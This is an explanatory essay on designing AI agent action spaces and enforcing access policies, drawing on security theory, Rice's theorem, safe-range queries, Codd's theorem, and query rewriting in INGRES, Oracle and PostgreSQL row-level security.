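# Expressive action spaces and enforceable restrictions for AI agents

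## Action spaces, policies and ways to enforce them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it look things up and change things, for example by reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. The *action space* of an agent is the set of all actions it can express through that connection. Developers choose the action space when they build the agent. A wide one lets the agent take on tasks that nobody foresaw, but makes it harder to guarantee that the agent stays within its permissions, because someone has to decide whether to allow each action the agent could express. Computer scientists were already working on this trade-off in the 1970s, when the open-ended requests came from people and ordinary programs, and much of their theory also applies to AI agents.

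Action spaces have been growing. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting models to software. The share of use involving tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of that rise came from general-purpose tools, such as tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which is a rough measure because a downloaded tool may never run.

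### One assistant, three interfaces

Suppose a company gives Ben an assistant for its calendar. The calendar is a relational database, which keeps everything in tables. Each row records one fact.

| Table | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Users | id, name | (1, Ana), (2, Ben), (3, Chi) |
| Events | id, title | (5, Budget), (6, Party) |
| Attendances | user_id, event_id | (1, 5), (2, 5), (3, 6) |

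The row (2, 5) in Attendances means that user 2, Ben, attends event 5, the budget meeting. A *query* is a question put to the database, and its answer is again a table. In SQL, the standard query language, this query finds the events Ben attends:

```
SELECT e.id, e.title
FROM Events e JOIN Attendances a ON a.event_id = e.id
WHERE a.user_id = 2
```

The query returns one row, (5, Budget). A *view* is a named query. If an administrator saves the query above as `MyEvents`, later queries can use `MyEvents` like a table, and the database recomputes its contents each time.

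The narrowest interface for Ben's assistant is a short menu of fixed tools, such as `my_events()` and `attendees(event)`. A developer writes the SQL behind each tool in advance, and the model supplies only the values. Google's *postgres-sql* tool works this way. In one of its examples, the model looks up a flight by filling in two placeholders in a prewritten statement, the airline code and the flight number. It cannot use either to name a different table or column. The same tool has a looser mode in which a placeholder can hold a table's name. In Google's example of this mode, the statement returns everything in whichever table the model picks, so a single placeholder lets the model read any table the connection can read. Google recommends the strict mode.

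The next step up is to let the model write the SQL. The `execute_sql_readonly` tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* runs any valid read-only statement with the privileges of the logged-in database user. Ben can now ask which colleagues share no event with him (the answer is Chi), although nobody built a tool for that question. The documentation for a similar tool, *mysql-execute-sql*, recommends it for human-in-the-loop assistants and advises against it for production agents.

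Finally, the assistant can write general code, such as a Python program or a series of shell commands. The code can query the calendar, draw a chart, save it and post it to a server outside the company. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) quotes the developer Jerry Liu, who thinks an agent with a filesystem and five to ten tools, including a code interpreter, is "just as general, if not more general" than one with over a hundred specialised tools. Using code can also be cheaper. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Cloudflare both reported that a model processes much less text when it writes code to call outside services than when it calls them directly. According to the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), code allows richer control flow, but its main drawbacks are runtime errors and the risk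 in the sandbox, the environment that is supposed to limit what the code can reach.

The number of tools is a poor guide to the size of an action space. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares an agent that has eight predefined workspace tools with an agent that has only one of them, a bash shell. Removing the other seven tools does little to limit what the agent can do, because it can still run arbitrary commands through the shell. It does remove some safeguards, since the predefined file tools check that the agent has read a file before writing to it.

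### Policies, soundness and loss

A *policy* is a rule that specifies which actions, results or flows of information are allowed. Suppose Ben's policy lets him see the list of users, his own attendances, the titles of the events he attends and the names of the other attendees. He may not see the party or Chi's presence at it.

Three sets are enough to describe how well a system enforces such a policy. Let *S* be the actions the policy allows, *U* the actions that would be useful to the person the agent works for, and *L* the actions the system lets through. Enforcement is *sound* if every action in *L* is also in *S*. It is *permissive* if it blocks few allowed actions, and perfectly permissive if it blocks none. The *loss* is the set of useful, allowed actions that the system blocks, which are those in both *U* and *S* but not in *L*. Five requests from Ben show how the sets differ.

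| Request | In *S* | In *U* | In *L*, two fixed tools | In *L*, SQL over all tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles of Ben's events | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Who attends Budget | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Colleagues who share no event with Ben | yes | yes | no | yes |
| All user names in reverse order | yes | no | no | yes |
| Title of event 6 | no | yes | no | yes |

On these requests, the menu is sound, and its only loss is the request in the third row. Ben loses nothing when the fourth is blocked. Unrestricted SQL has no loss but is unsound because it allows the request in the fifth row.

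A short menu of tools can still be unsound. If `attendees` accepts any event number, the model can pass it a 6 and learn that Chi is going to the party. The SQL behind the tool has to check that Ben attends the event, and the application has to supply Ben's ID number, because the model might supply Chi's instead. Google Cloud's *Use parameterized secure views* describes a ready-made database view for this, with a parameter such as `app_user_id` that restricts it to one user's rows.

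The idea of soundness goes back to *The Enforcement of Security Policies for Computation* (Jones and Lipton, 1975), which used it to compare different mechanisms for the same policy. The paper showed that the union of two sound mechanisms is also sound and at least as complete as either, because if *L₁* and *L₂* both lie inside *S*, so does their union, and the loss cannot grow. It also showed that a best possible sound mechanism always exists, but that there is not always a way to construct it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) observed that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but blocks harmless behaviour. The strictest policy permits nothing, so soundness is easy to achieve unless the loss must also be small.

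All this assumes that *S* has already been specified, which is a large assumption for agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a guarantee needs a policy in a formal language, usually over a fixed vocabulary of actions, but people give agents instructions like "do not share sensitive data" and agents combine tools as they go. Someone has to decide which data count as sensitive before a mechanism can enforce that instruction, and even perfect enforcement does not correct a mistake in *S*.

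### Four means of enforcement

A designer can restrict an agent's language so that it cannot express forbidden actions. *HarnessSQL* (2026) gives its database agent only four actions (list the tables, inspect a table's definition, try out a bounded read-only query, submit an answer) and switches off the shell, the filesystem and the code tools. The agent cannot ask to delete a file, so nobody has to write a check for deletions. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) recommends choosing the least powerful web language that suits the purpose, because the more a language can compute, the less anyone can tell about a program written in it without running it. Its main concern is the reuse of information, but it adds that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure. It also concedes that a language can be too weak, and that clumsy workarounds bring back the complexity.

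Another option is to keep the language and have a checker accept or reject each request before it runs. Accepted requests run unchanged and at full speed. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider proved that a checker can enforce a policy exactly if and only if an algorithm can decide from the program whether it complies. One such policy is "the program stops within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the checker can try every input of that length, which is slow but finite. No algorithm can decide whether every program eventually stops, so a checker cannot enforce "the program eventually stops" exactly. It can ensure that every accepted program stops by enforcing the 100-step limit instead, but it then rejects a program that would have stopped at step 101.

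A system can also *rewrite* the request into a safe one. Hamlen and colleagues require that the result always comply with the policy, and that it be equivalent to the original if the original already complied. For Ben, the system could replace `Events` with `MyEvents` in whatever he submits, so that a query for all titles returns only Budget. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence must stay secret. The rewriter changes the program so that any directory listing it requests omits the file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and changes nothing if the program would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't have to work out which it would have done. However, a request outside the policy may get an answer to a different question, with no error message. If Ben asks how many events the company has, he gets 1 instead of 2.

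A monitor can instead watch the program as it runs and step in when the next action would break the policy. Schneider's standard example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, moves to "file read" at the first read, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send. Its decision depends on the *trace*, the record of actions already taken and the results they returned, which is available as the program runs. Because the monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do, it can enforce rules that a checker cannot decide in advance. However, monitoring slows the program down, and it may detect a violation late, leaving half-finished work to undo. The monitor must also see every relevant action, which security engineers call complete mediation.

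Monitors also observe only one run at a time. Suppose a script looks up whether Chi is going to the party and emails Ana only if she is. If Chi isn't going, the monitor observes no email and no violation, but Ana can still learn about Chi's plans from the missing email if she knows how the script works. Whether information flows depends on what the program *would* have done with other data, and Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the policy that forbids such flows. It has to enforce a stricter one, for example by blocking every email after the lookup.

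### Rice's theorem

The checker's difficulty with programs that eventually stop is an instance of Rice's theorem, proved in 1951. The theorem applies to properties of what programs do, not of how their text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

In the calendar example, any program *A* that only computes and never touches the database can be used to build a program *B* that runs *A* on a given input, discards the result, and then reads Chi's row in Attendances. If *A* eventually stops, *B* breaks Ben's policy. If *A* runs forever, *B* never reaches the read and is harmless. A checker that was right about every such *B* could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

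So a checker that always gives an answer must sometimes be wrong. If it is sound, it never accepts a violation, so all its errors are refusals of harmless programs. It must refuse infinitely many of these, because if there were only finitely many, the designer could list them as exceptions and get a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

A strict time limit makes the question decidable in principle, since one can simulate the program up to the limit, but checking then takes about as much computation as running the program. The theorem also applies only to languages in which one can write any program. Core SQL is less expressive, and algorithms exist for some questions about its queries but not for others, including some that arise with authorization views, which define what a given user may learn.

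### Wordings and tasks

Rice's theorem applies to programs, and the same task can be written as many different programs. The long query for Ben's events and the short `SELECT id, title FROM MyEvents` give the same answer whatever the database contains. A checker that accepts only queries over approved views can refuse the long one and accept the short one just by reading the table names. It blocks an allowed and useful query, but no task is lost as long as whoever writes the query knows to use the view. *Expressive power* is the range of distinct tasks, such as questions or jobs, that a language can state, regardless of wording.

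The same approach works even for general code, if a monitor can enforce the policy. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must never write to a disk's boot sector, the part that starts the machine. No checker can decide whether an arbitrary program obeys this rule. But a rewriter can give any program a guard that looks one step ahead and halts the program just before a forbidden write. A checker can then accept only programs with this guard built in. It recognises the guard from the program's text, which Rice's theorem does not rule out. The checker refuses nearly every program as first written, including harmless ones, as the theorem requires. But every harmless program has a guarded version that does the same thing, so every permitted task is still possible.

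To judge a restriction in practice, we therefore need to know whether each task it should allow still has an accepted wording, and whether the agent can find that wording. For database queries, theorists answered the first question with safe-range queries, which they define by a simple test on the query's text.

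## Safe queries as a restriction without loss

A query in the *relational calculus* is a logical formula with some variables left open, and its answer is every combination of values that makes the formula true. The simplest formulas are equations such as `x = 2` and table entries such as `Attendances(x, y)`, which is true if user x attends event y. Larger formulas combine these with "and", "or", "not", "exists" and "for all". This one asks for Ben's events:

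```
{ e, t | Events(e, t) and Attendances(2, e) }
```

The formula describes the answer without telling the database where to look for it, which causes trouble once "not" comes in. Suppose Dev joins the company as user 4 and has no events yet. To find people like Dev, someone asks for all x that attend no event:

```
{ x | not exists y: Attendances(x, y) }
```

The answer includes user 4, but also the number 5, because no user with that ID attends anything, and the word "Budget". If x ranges over the twelve values in the three tables, the answer has nine members, all except 1, 2 and 3. If x ranges over all numbers and strings, the answer is infinite. Giving x a type, such as "user ID", does not fully solve the problem. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu (1995) point out in *Adding Negation*, a chapter of their textbook *Foundations of Databases*, that the answer then depends on whether the type covers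 only current members or also potential ones, and that users rarely know which.

A query is *domain independent* if its answer depends only on the stored data and not on what other values exist. Formally, let *q_d(I)* be the answer to query *q* on database *I* when the variables range over a set *d*, which must contain at least the values in *I* and *q*. The query is domain independent if *q_d(I) = q_d′(I)* for every database *I* and any two such sets *d* and *d′*. A query can have a finite answer without being domain independent. Suppose a table R holds the pairs (3, 1), (3, 2) and so on up to (3, 5), and a query asks for every x such that `R(x, y)` is true for all y. The answer is 3 if *d* contains only the values 1 to 5, and empty if *d* also contains 6.

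No algorithm can decide whether a calculus query is domain independent, as Di Paola first showed in 1969. For any domain-independent yes/no question φ about a database, we can write a query for all x such that φ is true and x attends no event. If no database makes φ true, the answer is always empty, so the query is domain independent. If some database makes φ true, the answer on that database includes every value in the domain that attends no event, so it changes with the domain and the query is not domain independent. We could therefore use an algorithm for domain independence to decide whether any database makes φ true, which is impossible by Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950.

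### The safe-range test

Since an exact test is impossible, database theorists settled for checking only how a formula is written. Abiteboul and colleagues present one such test, called *safe range*, where "safe" means that the answer is well defined. The idea is to check that some part of the formula restricts each variable to values in the database or the query.

The test first puts the formula into a standard form. It renames variables so that no two quantifiers ("exists" or "for all") use the same variable. It replaces "for all x, F" by "there is no x for which F fails", and "if F then G" by "not F, or G". Then it moves each "not" inwards until the "not" is directly in front of a table entry, an equation or an "exists". Once the formula is in this form, the test computes which variables each part restricts, starting with the smallest parts and working outwards.

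| Part of the formula | Variables it restricts |
|---|---|
| `R(x, y, ...)`, where R is a stored table | all variables in it |
| `x = a`, where a is a constant | x |
| `F and G` | those that F or G restricts |
| `F and x = y` | those that F restricts, plus both x and y if F restricts either |
| `F or G` | only those that F and G both restrict |
| `not F` | none |
| `exists x: F` | those that F restricts, except x; if F does not restrict x, the test rejects the whole query |

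A query passes if its formula restricts all its open variables. A stored table restricts its variables because it has finitely many rows. With "and", a value has to satisfy both parts, so only one of them needs to restrict the variable. With "or", a value has to satisfy only one part, so both must restrict the variable. "Not" restricts nothing, because the values that fail a condition can be anything. The rule for "exists x" ensures that the database never has to search an unlimited set for a suitable x.

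In the query for all x that attend no event, `Attendances(x, y)` restricts x and y. The "exists y" passes and leaves x, but then the "not" discards x. Nothing restricts the open variable, so the test rejects the query. What the person probably meant was all *users* who attend no event:

```
{ x | (exists n: Users(x, n)) and not exists y: Attendances(x, y) }
```

Here the first part restricts x. The "and" keeps that restriction even though the second part adds none. The test accepts the query, and the query's answer is 4.

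This kind of slip is easy to make and can stay hidden for a long time. Consider the events that every user attends:

```
{ e | (exists t: Events(e, t)) and
      for all u: if (exists n: Users(u, n)) then Attendances(u, e) }
```

In standard form, the second line becomes "there is no u such that u is a user and u does not attend e". The Users table restricts u, the Events table restricts e, and the query passes the test. Without the first line, the query still gives the right answer as long as the company has at least one user. But if the Users table is empty, every value in the universe counts as an event that all users attend. The test rejects the shorter version without looking at any data.

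It also rejects some queries that could never go wrong:

```
{ x | (exists n: Users(x, n)) or
      (Events(6, "Party") and not Events(6, "Party")) }
```

The second branch contradicts itself, so the query always returns exactly the user IDs. But an "or" restricts a variable only if both branches do, and the second branch doesn't mention x, so x counts as unrestricted and the query fails the test. The test accepts `{ x | exists n: Users(x, n) }`, which returns the same answer as the original query on every database.

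A stronger test could detect this contradiction, but no test can detect all of them, because the second branch could be any φ from the proof above. As with programs, any sound test must therefore reject some harmless queries. Researchers have proposed many tests, including some that accept more queries than safe range does, but the queries these accept are considerably harder to translate into operations that a database can run.

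### Codd's theorem

The *relational algebra* builds answers step by step from stored tables. Its operations select rows, keep some columns and drop others, pair the rows of two tables, merge two tables, or remove from one table the rows of another. Each step turns finite tables into a finite table. In SQL, which grew out of the algebra, the users who attend no event are

```
SELECT id FROM Users
EXCEPT
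SELECT user_id FROM Attendances
```

The algebra offers no way to ask for "everything that attends no event", because a subtraction needs a table to subtract from.

Codd's theorem states that the safe-range calculus, the domain-independent calculus and the relational algebra express exactly the same queries. Codd introduced the equivalence of algebra and calculus to database researchers in 1972, although logicians had known a version of it since the 1940s. The lecture slides *Codd’s Theorem* (Pichler, 2011) extend the equivalence to SQL without aggregates such as sums and counts.

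The proof translates each language into another. It turns an algebra expression into a calculus formula one operation at a time. A stored table becomes a table entry, selecting rows becomes "and" with an equation, dropping a column becomes "exists", and merging two tables becomes "or". Removing the rows of G from F becomes "F and not G". The resulting formula always passes the safe-range test because each "not G" is joined by "and" to an F that restricts the variables of G, and both branches of an "or" restrict the same variables, since the algebra merges only tables with matching columns.

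In the other direction, let *q* be any domain-independent query. Its answer is the same over every domain, so we can use the smallest one, which contains only the values that occur in the database or in *q*. The algebra can collect these values in a one-column table D by merging all the columns of all the tables and adding the constants from *q*. Each part of the formula then has a counterpart in the algebra. If a part F has one open variable, "not F" becomes D minus the answer to F. If F has two, D paired with itself replaces D. If the branches of an "or" have different variables, D fills the missing columns. The resulting algebra expression gives the same answer as *q*, and the first translation turns it into a safe-range query.

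To complete the proof, Abiteboul and colleagues translate safe-range queries directly into the algebra and show that each query's answer stays the same over every domain. So every safe-range query is domain independent. The safe-range test rejects infinitely many domain-independent formulas, but each of them has an equivalent that passes.

The translation works even though domain independence is undecidable, because it doesn't require checking whether *q* is domain independent. It can be applied to any formula, and it is guaranteed to preserve the answer if the formula is domain independent. If we translate the query for all x that attend no event, which is not domain independent, we get an acceptable query that returns the nine values in the database other than 1, 2 and 3. That answer is well defined but useless, and the user gets no error message.

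The theorem compares the restricted calculus with the full calculus, which has its own limits. For example, neither can express a query for everyone Ana could reach through a chain of shared events of any length, which requires a stronger language.

### Finding an accepted wording

An accepted wording is little help if a person or an agent cannot find it. *Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries* (Raszyk, Basin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a shop, where a brand is suspicious if some user gave all of its products the same score. The direct translation into the calculus is short and domain independent, but the safe-range test rejects it because any user and any score satisfy the condition when a brand has no products, so nothing restricts those two variables. The version in the algebra has to draw the candidate pairs of user and score from the table of reviews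 and add the brands without products separately. Raszyk and colleagues think that only the best students on an undergraduate database course would find it.

Their program automatically translates any calculus query, domain independent or not, into two safe-range queries, assuming the domain is infinite. The first determines whether the original query has an infinite answer on the current database, and the second returns the answer if it is finite. The program then converts both into SQL, so an ordinary database system such as PostgreSQL can run them. Using the table D of all values would make queries impractically slow, so the program draws candidates from smaller tables chosen for each variable. In tests on Amazon reviews and artificial data, it outperformed the earlier translation by Van Gelder and Topor.

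For one given database, an algorithm can decide whether the answer is infinite. This does not contradict Di Paola's result, which concerns all possible databases at once. Ailamazyan and colleagues showed in 1986 that the algorithm can add a few new values to the domain, one for each variable in the query, and evaluate the query over this finite set. If a new value turns up in the answer, any other unknown value could take its place, so the true answer is infinite. For the query about x attending no event, we could add the word "zebra", which would appear in the answer. Like a monitor, this check only has to handle the case it is given.

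### Which other properties allow this

It would be convenient if every desirable property had its own safe-range test. *Embedded Finite Models and Constraint Databases* (Libkin, 2006) defines the requirement. A class of queries has an *effective syntax* if an algorithm can list queries from the class such that every query in the class is equivalent to one on the list. Codd's theorem provides an effective syntax for the domain-independent queries. The same definition can be applied to programs.

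Programs that stop on every input have no effective syntax. Suppose there were a programming language in which every program takes a whole number, eventually stops and returns a whole number. Suppose also that we can list its programs as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, and run them. The results might start like this:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | **3** | 1 | 4 |
| P₁ | 0 | **0** | 0 |
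| P₂ | 5 | 7 | **2** |

Now define a function *d* by *d(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1*. Its first values are 4, 1 and 3, each one more than the entry on the diagonal. A program can compute *d(n)* by finding Pₙ in the list, running it on *n* until it stops, and adding one to the result. But *d* differs from every Pₙ on input *n*, so no program in the language computes it. Adding *d* to the language doesn't help, because the same construction then produces another missing function. A language in which every program stops therefore lacks some functions that a program outside the language could compute while still stopping on every input, and rewriting programs within the language can't recover those tasks.

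This argument doesn't apply to the calculus, which is too weak to express the diagonal query. That query would have to evaluate every other calculus query, and no calculus query can do that. The construction therefore produces a query outside the language and doesn't reveal a missing one within it. A time limit is similar. "Stops within *n*² steps on inputs of length *n*" has an effective syntax, since we can build a clock into every program, and the diagonal function takes longer than the clock allows.

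Databases can run into the same obstacle as programs when their queries use built-in functions and relations on an infinite set of values. *Finite Queries Do Not Have Effective Syntax* (Stolboushkin and Taitslin, 1999) establishes this result. *On problems of databases over a fixed infinite universe* (Belegradek, Stolboushkin and Taitslin, 1999) shows that this can happen even if the built-in relations are computable and an algorithm can decide every logical statement about them. Libkin sketches an example in which the values include programs, inputs and records of partial runs, and a built-in relation connects each record to its program and input. For any program M, one can write a query that takes a stored input and returns all partial runs of M on it. There are finitely many if M stops, and one for every number of steps if it runs forever. The query therefore has a finite answer on every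 database exactly when M stops on every input. An effective syntax for finite queries would give us a list of all programs that always stop, which the diagonal argument rules out.

Arithmetic on real numbers is better behaved, although answers can include numbers that are not stored in the database. If a table S holds the number 5, the query `{ x | exists y: S(y) and x·x = y }` returns √5 and −√5. *Safe Constraint Queries* (Benedikt and Libkin, 2000) gives a syntax for all queries with finite answers in the calculus with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. In the version for polynomials in Libkin's chapter, each query comes with a finite list of polynomials whose coefficients are filled in from stored values. The query may return only roots of these polynomials, so its answer is always finite. Conversely, an algorithm can compute from any formula a list of polynomials with which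 the query returns the formula's answer on every database where that answer is finite.

Libkin also describes a method that is less elegant but explains more. A set of real numbers defined by polynomial inequalities is a finite collection of points and intervals, so it is infinite only if it contains an interval. The calculus can express this test, so we can add the condition "and the answer contains no interval" to any query. The condition leaves a finite answer unchanged and makes an infinite one empty. The guard against writing to the boot sector worked in the same way. In both cases, the restricted language can itself check the case at hand before any harm is done. It cannot do so in the example with partial runs, because the language provides no way to tell whether a given record is the last one.

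Practical query languages lie in between. Guagliardo, Libkin and colleagues (2025) report in *Queries with External Predicates* that no query in two standard industry benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-DS, stays within the pure relational algebra. Real queries use arithmetic and user-defined functions, which the database runs as black boxes. SQL keeps answers finite by requiring a function's inputs before returning its output. A SQL query can add two stored numbers, but it cannot return all pairs of numbers whose difference is a stored number. Some newer languages are less strict, and for them no algorithm can decide in general whether a query has a finite answer. Guagliardo and colleagues developed rules that track which values a database can compute from which others. The rules reject some harmless queries, though in certain restricted cases every computable query has an equivalent that they accept.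 The researchers also advise against checking a translated version of the query, because the error messages would then refer to text that the user never wrote. An agent repairing its own query from such messages would have the same difficulty.

Allowing only safe queries doesn't hide the party from Ben. The query `{ t | Events(6, t) }` is safe range and has one well-defined answer, which Ben isn't allowed to see. Domain independence restricts what an answer can depend on, not who receives it. To enforce permissions, a system also has to control which rows a query can reach. INGRES, one of the first relational database systems, did this by rewriting each query before running it.

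## Rewriting queries, from INGRES to SQL written by agents

The developers of INGRES, at the University of California, Berkeley, gave users a full query language and wanted to limit what each user could read with it. *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification* (Stonebraker and Wong, 1974) proposed adding the user's restrictions to the text of each query before the database runs it. The database can then run the new query without further checks, whereas some other designs of the time called a checking procedure whenever a query touched the data.

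Their examples use a table of employees with columns for name, department, salary and manager. Suppose Smith may see only his own row, and he asks for Jones's salary. In SQL, his query is

```
SELECT salary FROM Employee WHERE name = 'Jones'
```

and INGRES turns it into

```
SELECT salary FROM Employee WHERE name = 'Jones' AND name = 'Smith'
```

No row meets both conditions, so Smith gets an empty answer. If he asks for all salaries, he gets only his own. The rewriter only has to find each place where the query reads the Employee table and add the condition there, so it can handle every query in the language without working out what the query means.

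An administrator can give a user several rules, each with a list of columns and a condition on the rows. For each mention of a table in a query, INGRES finds the rules that cover every column the query uses from it. It connects the conditions of these rules with "or" and adds the result to the query with "and". In one example, Jones may see the names, departments and managers of all employees except Baker. Another rule lets him see the names, salaries and managers of employees who earn more than their managers. When he asks who manages Adams, his query uses names and managers, which both rules cover. INGRES therefore adds the condition that the employee either is not Baker or earns more than their manager.

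This procedure is sound but sometimes blocks too much. Suppose Jones asks for the names of all employees who earn more than their managers, which the second rule allows. His query uses the Employee table twice, once for the employee and once for the manager. INGRES adds the rule's condition in both places, so the answer includes only employees whose managers also earn more than *their* managers. Jones can get the full list by asking for all names and salaries without any comparison, because INGRES then adds the comparison. But he would have to know the rule and how INGRES applies it to find this wording. Stonebraker and Wong considered a more precise procedure and decided it wasn't worth the complexity.

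They expected the extra conditions to add little time in most cases. A condition can even speed up a query by letting the database use an index, a sorted list that leads directly to the matching rows.

### Row filters in current databases

Commercial databases adopted the same method. In Oracle's Virtual Private Database, an administrator attaches a function to a table. The function returns a condition, and the database adds it as a WHERE clause whenever someone queries the table. In an example from Oracle's manual, `SELECT * FROM OE.ORDERS` becomes `SELECT * FROM OE.ORDERS WHERE SALES_REP_ID = 159`. The condition can also take the user's number from a protected store that the database fills at login, so one condition can serve 50,000 customers. An agent can't get around the filter by putting someone else's number in its query.

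PostgreSQL's version is called *row-level security*. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes policies that restrict, for each user, which rows a query can return and which rows a command can insert, change or delete. Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*, a copy of a later edition of the manual, adds that these policies never apply to superusers and by default don't apply to the table's owner. An agent connected through the owner's account can therefore read every row by default.

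For Ben, the administrator can leave the Users table open and filter the other two. In Events, he may see the events he attends, and in Attendances, all rows for those events. If his assistant asks for all titles, the database runs

```
SELECT title FROM Events
WHERE id IN (SELECT event_id FROM Attendances WHERE user_id = 2)
```

and returns Budget. The assistant can now write any SELECT statement it likes. A query for the title of event 6 returns nothing, and a query for colleagues who share no event with Ben still returns Chi. On the five requests that separated the fixed tools from unrestricted SQL, the filters let through no forbidden information and block nothing useful.

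Oracle now sells this method for agents. In a technical brief on its Deep Data Security product, Oracle (2026) argues that agents bypass checks in application code because they write their own SQL, and that confining them to predefined calls makes them less useful. According to the brief, the product builds on Virtual Private Database and "transparently rewrites queries". Like INGRES, it combines a user's permissions with "or". It can also hide single values in a row by replacing them with NULL, the SQL marker for a missing value. Developers can use a special function to tell a hidden value from a missing one.

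### The Truman model

With these filters in place, a count of all events still returns 1 instead of 2 for Ben, and nothing shows him or the model that the database counted only the events that passed the filters.

In 2004, Rizvi and colleagues called this approach the *Truman model*, after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero lives on a television set without knowing it. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, define it with one equation. If *D* is the database, *Dᵤ* the part that user *u* may see, *Q* the submitted query and *Qₛ* the rewritten one, then

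*Qₛ(D) = Q(Dᵤ)*.

The user gets the answer the query would return on a smaller database. Ben's smaller database contains all the users, one event and two attendances. In an example by Kanza and colleagues, a student called Alice is allowed to see only her own grades. She asks for the highest grade in her database course, gets her own highest grade, and may conclude that she is top of the class.

The equation makes enforcement sound, since *Dᵤ* contains only what the user may see. It also ensures that two wordings of the same question get the same answer. INGRES couldn't always ensure this, because it let administrators exempt averages over a whole table from the filter. Stonebraker and Wong describe a user, Adams, who may see only the toy department. If he asks for the average salary, he gets the company-wide average. If he adds a condition that is true of everyone, such as "the name comes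 after AAAAA", he gets the toy department's average.

Some rewritten queries return too few rows, and others return false rows. For example, the query for users who attend no event subtracts everyone listed in Attendances from the list of users. In the calendar with its three original users, everyone attends something, so the true answer is empty. But the filter hides Chi's attendance at the party from Ben, so when Ben runs the query, the database doesn't subtract Chi and wrongly returns Chi as a user who attends no event. The query for colleagues who share no event with Ben also subtracts one list from another, but it is always right because the filter shows Ben every attendance at his own events. To tell which of the two queries is reliable, the assistant would have to know the filter and work out what it hides.

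### Criteria for a correct rewrite

*On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2006) sets out three requirements for a system that restricts reading. Let *A(D, P, Q)* be the system's answer to query *Q* on database *D* under policy *P*, and let *Q(D)* be the true answer. The system may replace individual values in an answer with the mark "unauthorized".

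Their first requirement is that the system never return wrong information. *A(D, P, Q)* may leave out rows of *Q(D)*, but every row it contains must match one in *Q(D)*, apart from values marked "unauthorized". Wang and colleagues call such a system "sound", but this has little to do with sound enforcement, and *truthful* is a clearer name.

The second requirement, which they call "secure", is close to sound enforcement. If two databases *D* and *D′* look the same to a user under the policy, the system must give the same answer on both:

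*A(D, P, Q) = A(D′, P, Q)*.

The answer then can't depend on anything hidden. Finally, the system should be "maximum", returning as much information as the other two requirements allow.

Ben's count is secure but not truthful. Let *D* be the real calendar and *D′* the same calendar without the party and Chi's attendance at it. Ben can't tell them apart and gets the answer 1 on both, but the true count is 2 on *D* and 1 on *D′*. Returning 2 on *D* would be truthful but would reveal the hidden event, so no number is both truthful and secure. The best possible answer is a single row with the number marked "unauthorized".

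Hiding single values with NULL can also make an answer false. Wang and colleagues give the example of a table of five customers in which the policy hides the age of one, Nick, who is 34. A user asks for all customers except those aged 25 or over. The correct answer is only Jack, who is 21. An earlier system replaced Nick's age with NULL, so its search for customers aged 25 or over missed him, and the answer included him along with Jack. Wang and colleagues observed similar problems in the version of Virtual Private Database that hides columns.

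Their remedy treats the two sides of a subtraction differently. The system starts with the rows that certainly belong in the first list and subtracts every row that *might* belong in the second. It drops Nick because he might be 25 or over. It would drop him whatever his age, so his absence reveals nothing about it. When Ben asks for the users who attend no event, the system has to subtract everyone who might attend an event that he can't see. That could be anybody, so Ben gets an empty answer.

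The remedy takes time because the database has to compare the two lists row by row. In tests on the hardware of the day, queries with a subtraction took under 2 seconds on tables of 10,000 rows, and 8 or 21 seconds on 100,000 rows, depending on how many rows shared the same values. The remedy is also not maximum. If the condition is "under 30, or 30 and over", Nick meets it whatever his age, and the system could safely include him if it recognised that the condition is always true. No algorithm can do this for every condition if conditions may multiply whole numbers.

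Even a truthful system can mislead, because people and programs draw conclusions from missing rows. If Ben's assistant asks for all titles, it gets one correct row, but if it then counts the rows in Python, it gets the same wrong total as before. A fixed notice such as "this table shows only the events you attend" would warn the assistant without revealing anything about hidden rows, since it would appear whether or not there were any. In PostgreSQL, setting `row_security = off` leaves the policies in force, but the database reports an error where it would otherwise have filtered rows, according to notes on row-level security by Tessl. A more thorough alternative is to either run a query unchanged or reject it, but the system then has to decide which queries the policy allows.

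### Rules about how rows are combined

Row filters can only control which rows a query reads. Suppose the company lets everyone see attendance figures, as long as each figure covers at least two people. The assistant asks for the number of attendees at each event:

```
SELECT e.title, COUNT(*)
FROM Events e JOIN Attendances a ON a.event_id = e.id
GROUP BY e.id, e.title
```

Without any policy, the query returns 2 for Budget and 1 for Party. The company's rule prohibits the second figure because it describes Chi alone. A row filter has to accept or reject Chi's attendance row before the database determines which other rows go into the same figure. If the filter accepts the row, a query can also show it on its own. If the filter rejects it, Chi is missing from every total, including those where she would be one of many.

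*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) gives examples from several industries of policies that let a person or agent read all the data but restrict what a query does with it. A hospital may let a doctor read customer profiles and health records but forbid combining them by customer number without the patient's consent. An American education law requires schools to report results separately for protected groups, so an analyst can break the law by combining too many rows.

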